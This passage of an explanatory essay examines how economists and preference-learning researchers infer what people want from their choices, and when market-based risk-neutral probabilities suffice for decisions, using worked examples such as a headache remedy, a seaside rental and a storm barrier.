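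A harder problem is that one mistake can have several plausible causes. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would commit to this now if she could. When the time comes, she asks for it. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is better for her. Or she may have wanted a natural birth throughout but lacked the self-control, in which case a binding commitment would have been better. We can infer from her choices that her prediction was wrong, but not which of her two preferences to respect.

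Other evidence can make one cause more likely. In a study by Louis Giordano and colleagues, heroin addicts stated, with real money at stake, how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently taken a dose offered significantly less than those who were deprived, although the future situation was the same for both groups. This suggests that even people with long experience of craving underestimate it when they don't feel it.

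Economists now use assumptions of this kind in policy work. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes studies that assume people pursue their aims by imperfect means, and says that published results now show the value of this approach. The studies still have to specify how those means are imperfect.

### A criterion that never overrules choice

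Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define a person's welfare directly by her choices, rather than treating the choices as evidence of hidden aims. On their criterion, x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses each when both are available, the criterion doesn't rank them.

Suppose Nora chooses the remedy over tea, tea over keeping her money, and keeping her money over the remedy. These choices form a cycle, so no ordinary ranking fits them. Suppose also that she chooses the remedy when all three options are available. By the criterion, the remedy is better than tea because she never chooses tea when the remedy is available. Tea is better than keeping her money because she never keeps her money when tea is available. But she has sometimes chosen the remedy over keeping her money and sometimes done the reverse,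 so the criterion leaves those two unranked and the cycle is gone.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion never ranks options in a cycle, however erratic a person's choices are, as long as those choices include one from every finite set of options. They also prove that it makes as many comparisons as possible without ever implying that a person could have improved on something she chose.

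Because of this caution, the criterion often cannot determine which option is better. Suppose Nora will pay up to 15 for the remedy after she sees a low number and up to 30 after she sees a high one. By this criterion, buying is better for her at a price of 10 and worse at 40, but the result is undetermined at any price between 15 and 30. That range shrinks as the number influences her less. If the number had no effect, the criterion would give the same answers as standard economics.

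The opposite problem arises if Nora always buys the remedy because she mistakenly thinks it works. Under the criterion, she is then better off with it. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an observer to exclude choices that a person made while she misunderstood her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. No one concludes that these visitors want to be hit by a car. Evidence from psychology or neuroscience, or a simple test of what someone knows, can show which choices to exclude. If a test shows that Nora has misunderstood the trials, the observer can look instead at what she chooses once she understands them.

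Knowing which choices to exclude is harder if the problem is habit. Suppose Nora decides at home not to buy the remedy but buys it when she reaches the shop. One observer may think she judges best away from temptation, and another may think she appreciates the remedy only when it is in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel say her choices can't settle which observer is right. They consider asking people which of their own choices to respect, but the answer would be another choice, and Nora would have to give it either at home or in the shop.

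Bernheim argues separately that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both have serious conceptual difficulties. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion avoids the puzzle of the anti-rational Nora because it makes no claim about what she really wants. That is reasonable for a government that prefers not to second-guess its citizens, but less helpful to someone who already suspects that Nora acts against her own aims. And when observers decide which choices to exclude, they are judging when people reason well, and that judgment partly describes the planner.

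### Learning biases from data

An observer might be able to learn how a person plans from their behaviour instead of assuming it. Owain Evans and colleagues tried to infer preferences and biases together. Their programs modelled people who might plan only a few steps ahead or give too much weight to the present, and used Bayes' rule to find the combination of bias and preference that best explained those people's choices. For example, someone who prefers $10 today to $12 next month, but prefers $12 in thirteen months to $10 in twelve, is probably biased towards the present.

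We can use data to choose among the candidate planners because the list is short and every planner on it tries to get what she wants. If the list also included anti-rational planners, each explanation would have a counterpart, with both the planner and her preferences reversed, that fit the data equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a 2019 conference submission that searches a much larger set of planners. Its program starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person with systematic biases. They call this a promising first attempt. The starting point still matters, because a program that started with an anti-rational planner could fit the same behaviour.

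Researchers can also learn the planner from tasks whose reward they already know, then use it where the reward is unknown. An experimenter might pay Nora to judge whether various treatments work, and discover that she trusts anecdotes more than trials. If she reasons the same way at the pharmacy, her purchases probably reflect a false belief. This inference assumes that she wants the payment and that she reasons about other treatments as she does about her own headaches. Both assumptions are plausible, but the second could easily be wrong.

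Most recent work makes a simpler assumption, that people are rational apart from random noise. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from sequences of choices. Methods in both fields commonly lead to the same formula, in which the probability of an action is

exp(Q/σ)/(sum of exp(Q/σ) over all available actions)

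Q is the total value of the action to the person, including its expected later consequences, and σ is the amount of noise. Economists usually suppose that the person always picks the best action, and that choices look noisy because the observer sees only some of the person's reasons. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning suppose that the noise arises because people prefer some randomness in their behaviour.

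If Nora buys the remedy in 88% of months and otherwise buys nothing, the formula implies that buying is worth 2σ more to her than not buying. So her behaviour reveals only the ratio of that difference to the noise, σ. Researchers can infer which option she values more only by assuming that σ is positive, meaning that she more often chooses the option she values more. If σ were negative, the same 88% would mean that she prefers not to buy.

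The formula also handles repeated mistakes poorly. If Nora buys the remedy nearly every month because of a false belief, a program that assumes her beliefs are accurate will infer that she likes the remedy itself.

The assumption works well enough for some practical purposes. Rawat and Rust describe a model with 360 million parameters that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Route recommendations based on it were 16% to 24% better by the developers' measure of quality. Travellers see the results of their choices every day, so they probably make few lasting mistakes. Nora's feedback is much less clear, since most headaches go away whether or not she takes anything.

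*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies someone who responds to another player's strategy and trades off reward against randomness. It assumes that the responses are approximately optimal and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Even with these assumptions, observing a single pair of strategies may not be enough to recover the exact reward function. The paper therefore aims for a reward function that predicts approximately the same responses as the true one, though a single pair can be too little for that too. Such a function is useful to a player who only needs to anticipate her opponent, but it would not help Nora's friend, who can already predict that she will buy the remedy and wants to know whether he should stop her.

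A good model of someone's mistakes can also harm her. In *Steering Fallible Consumers*, Paul Heidhues, Mats Köster and Botond Kőszegi study websites that steer customers towards products they are likely to buy. According to its abstract on Kőszegi's home page, steering based on high-quality information about customers' mistakes is typically harmful, sometimes extremely so. A website that learned why Nora buys the remedy could sell her many similar ones.

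### Which assumptions to add

People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes. Behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't produce this agreement by themselves, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, would make it possible to infer people's values.

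One possibility is to infer what a person wants from how that person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. If she calls because her cards make her likely to win, she wants the money. If she ignores her cards and calls because Bob's confident manner convinces her that he has the better hand, she wants him to win.

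The observer still has to know which part of Alice's reasoning is an estimate of her chance of winning. That would be easy if she were a computer program with accurately labelled variables, but a brain has no labels. Someone studying Nora's brain would have to decide which activity was a belief about headaches and which was a craving, and would probably rely on her behaviour to do so.

Most people would readily accept some normative assumptions, such as that Nora prefers less pain to more, other things being equal. Other assumptions are more controversial. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

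An observer might therefore prefer to let Nora judge her own purchases. If she learns that the remedy doesn't work and says she wasted her money, most people would take this as good evidence that she wanted relief. But people's statements about their values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. If Nora calls the remedy a waste of money in January and a comfort in June, the observer will have to decide which answer to believe.

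## When a decision needs only the mixture

Nora's friend has to know why she buys the remedy before he can decide whether to stop her. Someone who helps a person carry out her own aims may need to know less. He ranks her options by multiplying how likely each outcome is by how much it matters to her, so if he can observe the products, he doesn't need to know likelihood and importance separately. Robert Nau, a decision theorist at Duke University, has argued since the early 1990s that decision analysis and economics need only these products.

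### Two kinds of bet

The downhearted Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving her operation, and a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. He has to decide today whether to rent a house by the sea for her convalescence. If she lives, having the house would be worth $3,000 more to him than the rent. If she dies, the empty house would distress him so much that he would pay $8,000 never to have rented it. Renting would therefore gain him 3,000 units of utility if she lives and lose him 4,000 if she dies, since a dollar would then be worth half as much. At even odds he would lose 500 units on average, so he should not rent.

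An adviser can reach this conclusion without knowing Mr Smith's belief or his utilities. Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, divides the small bets that a person will accept into two sets. *Belief gambles* are ordinary bets on events, and they reveal probabilities multiplied by the marginal utility of money. From Mr Smith's belief gambles, the adviser gets a probability of 1/3 that his wife will die. *Preference gambles* reveal utilities divided by the marginal utility of money, which in this case are the dollar figures of 3,000 and 8,000. The adviser then calculates

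2/3 × 3,000 − 1/3 × 8,000 ≈ −667

and correctly tells Mr Smith not to rent.

To see why this works, let vₛ be the marginal utility of money in state s, and let Dₛ be the utility that one option adds over another in that state. Belief gambles reveal pₛ·vₛ/K, where K is the sum of pₛ·vₛ over all states. Preference gambles reveal Dₛ/vₛ. When the adviser multiplies them, vₛ cancels:

sum of (pₛ·vₛ/K) × (Dₛ/vₛ) = (sum of pₛ·Dₛ)/K

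K is positive, so the result has the same sign as the true difference in expected utility. Different beliefs can fit the same bets, but they all give the same pₛ·vₛ/K and Dₛ/vₛ, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the advice. But the adviser must use both distorted figures. If he combined the true utilities, 3,000 and −4,000, with the 1/3 from the bets, he would get +667 and tell Mr Smith to rent.

A preference gamble takes effect only if the person makes a particular choice. *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games* (Nau, 2011) constructs such bets for the players of a game. Mr Smith could announce in advance that, if he rents the house, he will also accept a bet that pays him $3 if his wife lives and costs him $8 if she dies. These amounts are one-thousandth of what renting the house is worth to him in money in each case, so he should want the bet exactly when he wants the house.

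If he then rents the house against his own interests, a bookmaker can exploit him by adding an ordinary bet at the odds he accepts.

| Mr Smith's payoff, in dollars | She lives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| Preference gamble, in force because he rented | +3.00 | −8.00 |
| Ordinary bet at his odds of 1 to 2 | −3.60 | +7.20 |
| Total | −0.60 | −0.80 |

If he doesn't rent, the preference gamble is called off and the bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit. Nau shows that, in general, the decision with the highest expected utility is the one that avoids arbitrage.

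The method requires bets small enough not to change what money is worth to the bettor. People may also want to hide their beliefs or mislead an opponent, and Nau takes the amount they are willing to reveal as given. The devastated Mr Smith poses a more serious problem. Money would mean nothing to him after his wife's death, so his vₛ in that state is zero, and no sum can express how much the empty house would hurt him, though it might hurt a great deal. Decisions about human extinction have the same problem.

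### Is there such a thing as pure belief?

De Finetti declared that probability does not exist, meaning that it is not a property of the world outside people's minds. Nau makes a different claim, that there is no numerical measure of belief separate from people's attitudes to money, only the rates at which they will bet. Savage and his successors obtained purer probabilities only by imagining prizes that are worth the same in every state. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, calls this a tacit counterfactual assumption, because it requires that a person be able to experience the same consequence in the same way whatever happens.

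Nau argues that people can learn from evidence without isolating their pure beliefs, because they can apply Bayes' rule directly to their betting rates. Mr Smith's betting odds on his wife's death are 1 to 2. If a scan gives a bad result that is three times as common among patients who die as among those who survive, his betting odds become 3 to 2. He would get the same answer if he updated his believed odds from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1 and then halved them to allow for the value of money. This works only if the scan result doesn't affect what money is worth to him once he knows whether she survives.

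Nau also uses betting rates to defend a common assumption in game theory, that all players start with the same probabilities. Real people's beliefs differ, but if the players have bet with one another until nobody wants to bet any more, their risk-neutral probabilities will agree, as those of Anna, Ben and Clara did. In *Research Summary*, Nau therefore interprets the shared probabilities as risk-neutral ones and allows the players' true beliefs to differ.

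These arguments show how much people can do without measuring pure belief, but they don't show that there is nothing to measure. That conclusion also requires the premise that a belief is real only if a bet can reveal it. Nau is more careful on this point, saying that probabilities and utilities are generally confounded if we can't credibly obtain people's intuitive judgments. Mrs Smith could ask her husband what he thinks of her chances, and he would say that they are even. His answer seems to describe something real, even though he has no money riding on it.

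Like anyone who consults an expert, she also needs his answer. The 1/3 from his bets works for his decision about the house, but not for her decision about the operation, which depends on her own values.

### A storm barrier

A town can build a barrier that costs 25 now and would prevent a loss of 100 if a storm comes next year. There is no interest. The residents think a storm has a probability of 0.2, and money would be worth twice as much to them if it came. The risk-neutral probability is therefore

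q = (0.2 × 2)/(0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1/3

The town should build the barrier. The saving comes when money is worth twice as much, so it is worth 1/3 × 100, or about 33, in money today. A planner who looked only at the forecast would reject the barrier, because the expected saving is only 0.2 × 100 = 20.

If storm contracts trade at 0.33, the planner can work out what the barrier is worth to residents from that price and the engineers' estimate of the damage. She doesn't need to know whether the price reflects a high chance of a storm or residents' greater need for money if one comes. The barrier would still be worth 33 if they believed the probability was 1/3 and valued money the same with or without a storm.

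Suppose a national railway company owns a depot in the town and can spend 25 on a barrier that would save it 100 in a storm. It agrees that the probability of a storm is 0.2. A local storm hardly affects the company's total wealth, so money is worth about the same to it whether or not the storm comes. The barrier is therefore worth 20 to the company, which is less than the 25 it would spend, so it should not build the barrier. If it used the market's figure of 33 instead, it would wrongly decide to build.

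The market's figure is the right one to use if the company can trade storm contracts. It could build the barrier for 25 and sell 100 contracts for 33 in total. If the storm came, the 100 saved by the barrier would cover the payout, so the company would be 8 better off whether or not it came. Nau and his colleague Jim Smith found more generally that a firm that can borrow and trade freely in a complete market will make the same investment decision whether it analyses a project with its own beliefs and tastes or with market prices. Nau compares the market to a "heat sink" that draws the firm's risk-neutral probabilities towards the market's. A company that can't sell the contracts has to rely on its own figures.

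### The Minneapolis Fed's case

Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, recommended the town planner's method to central banks. Kocherlakota (2012) argued that policymakers have to trade off gains and losses in different possible futures, so they should weigh each future by the value of resources in it. People often asked him whether risk-neutral probabilities forecast better than statistical models, but he argued that this is the wrong question for policymakers.

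Feldman, Kocherlakota and colleagues proved a version of this claim. Their planner acts for households with the same beliefs and tastes. To maximise the households' expected utility, she weights the money they would gain or lose in each state by pₛ·u'(Wₛ), and adjusts a policy until no small change would bring a further gain. Since q is proportional to these weights, a second planner who uses q instead would stop at the same point. The second planner needs to know only the state prices and the policy's effects, not the households' beliefs or marginal utilities.

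Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2016), in *Market-Based Expectations as a Tool for Policymakers*, compare using the mixture to using interest rates. Economists generally agree that governments should use market interest rates to weigh costs today against benefits later. They argue that weighing possible futures by statistical probabilities alone is like ignoring discounting.

Suppose a central bank has an inflation target of 2%, and shocks will push inflation one percentage point above or below the level the bank aims for, with equal probability. If money is worth 1.5 times as much to households when inflation is high as when it is low, the risk-neutral probability of high inflation is 0.6, and the risk-neutral average of inflation is 0.2 points above the ordinary forecast. The bank should therefore aim for 1.8%, so that the risk-neutral average is 2%.

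A central bank can estimate this average from break-even inflation rates, the differences in yield between ordinary and inflation-protected bonds. Kocherlakota (2012) concluded in *Optimal Outlooks* that a bank with an inflation target should keep break-even rates close to it. In 1997, Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford had warned that changes in the inflation risk premium were likely to contaminate such measures. Feldman and colleagues reply that the bank should use these measures precisely because the premium reflects how much households dislike inflation when it occurs.

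### Whose beliefs and whose money?

The households' beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the town's residents think a storm has a probability of 0.05, although one has come every five years on average for a century. The risk-neutral probability is then about 0.095, so the barrier appears to be worth less than 10 and the planner doesn't build it. Feldman and colleagues say that a planner who acts for households should respect their beliefs, and that there is no clear sense in which one person's probability is "truer" than another's. That position is reasonable for inflation after an unusual shock, but weak for storms with a long record. To replace the residents' 0.05 with 0.2, the planner has to know that money is worth twice as much to them in a storm, which requires separating their beliefs from their preferences.

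Prices may also fail to reflect the preferences of people who don't trade. Suppose poor residents who can't buy insurance would value money four times as much in a storm as otherwise. Their risk-neutral probability is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5, so the barrier is worth 50 to them. If it cost 40, a planner who used the market's 1/3 would wrongly reject it on their behalf.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but two facts reassure them. Most households could trade options if they wished, which suggests that those who don't would gain little, and some professional investors trade on behalf of households. They still advise caution, because many households find option trading costly. Their reply doesn't apply to people who have no savings to trade with.

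Willingness to pay rises with wealth, so a planner who adds up everyone's gains in money will also tend to favour policies that benefit the rich. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that transfers compensate anyone who would lose from a policy. Without such transfers, the planner has to decide how much each person's gains should count, and market prices don't determine that.

If the barrier also saves lives, the planner has to express that benefit as a sum of money in each state. Mr Smith's preference gambles provided this information, but storm contracts don't, because they are only belief gambles. *On the Use of Market-Based Probabilities for Policy Decisions* (Armenter, 2015) shows that converting benefits to money generally gives the right answer only if the planner measures these sums from the best policy, which is what she is trying to find.

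Even where traders and residents are the same people, there may be too few contracts to determine q. Feldman and colleagues suggest calculating upper and lower bounds when options trade rarely. If prices show only that q is between 0.15 and 0.30, the barrier is worth between 15 and 30. That is enough to accept it if it costs 10 or reject it if it costs 40, but not to decide if it costs 25. The bounds are likely to be widest for extreme events, which usually matter most to policymakers.

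### When policy changes the price

Traders who expect a barrier will price storm contracts differently from those who don't. Suppose each resident has 200 and logarithmic utility, and would lose 100 in a storm, so an extra unit of money is worth twice as much to them if a storm comes. If they each pay 25 for a barrier, they will have 175 whether or not a storm comes, and extra money will be worth the same in both cases.

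| What traders expect | Wealth in a storm | Wealth without a storm | q | Value of the barrier at q | Decision at a cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 100 | 200 | 1/3 | 33 | Build |
| A barrier | 175 | 175 | 1/5 | 20 | Don't build |

If the planner follows the price, she will always do the opposite of what traders expect. Building is the right decision, but only by a small margin. Without a barrier, residents are as well off as if they had 174.1 for certain, so it is worth paying up to 25.9 each. The figure of 33 is too high because the price reflects the value of one more unit of money in a storm, while the barrier provides 100 units, each worth less than the one before, and 20 is too low because it uses the value of money in a town that already has a barrier.

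Armenter found this problem in an example about a dam that prevents floods and irrigates crops. Rain has a 5% chance, but his figures give it a risk-neutral probability of about 21% if traders expect no dam and about 2% if they expect one. The dam is worth building, but a planner who used the 2% would reject it. The Minneapolis Fed's theorem avoids such cases by assuming that the planner can adjust the policy in small steps. That assumption suits an interest rate better than the flood-control dam that Feldman and colleagues use to introduce their argument.

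Risk-neutral probabilities are not always enough to choose a policy, even one made up of small steps. Suppose household income will be either 60 or 100, with equal probability, and a government can move money from the good state to the bad one. The best policy is to move 20, which leaves households with 80 in both. If traders expect this, both states have a risk-neutral probability of 1/2. At those probabilities, moving any amount has a net value of zero, so the government has no reason to choose 20 over 5. In their 2016 version, Feldman and colleagues credit Armenter with pointing out that their result depends on each further step of a policy bringing a smaller net benefit than the last, a condition that excludes simple transfers like this one.

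Bernanke and Woodford raised a different concern about feedback. If a central bank always keeps the market's inflation forecast at 2%, traders can't profit by forecasting better than the market, so they will stop gathering information and the price will no longer contain any. Feldman and colleagues reply that traders can still profit from options on particular inflation outcomes, such as inflation above 4%, and that arbitrage will carry what they learn into the price that the bank follows. This answers the concern where such options trade actively, but it doesn't help a planner when the price she follows depends on what traders expect her to do.

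Armenter still thinks that prices are useful to policymakers and are misleading in only a minority of cases. He suggests that a policymaker should use them to update what she already believes. For the barrier, she would have to estimate how wealthy the residents would be with and without it, and how much the value of money to them depends on their wealth. She could then correct the market's 33 or 20 to 25.9, but she would need some of the knowledge about residents that the price was supposed to make unnecessary.
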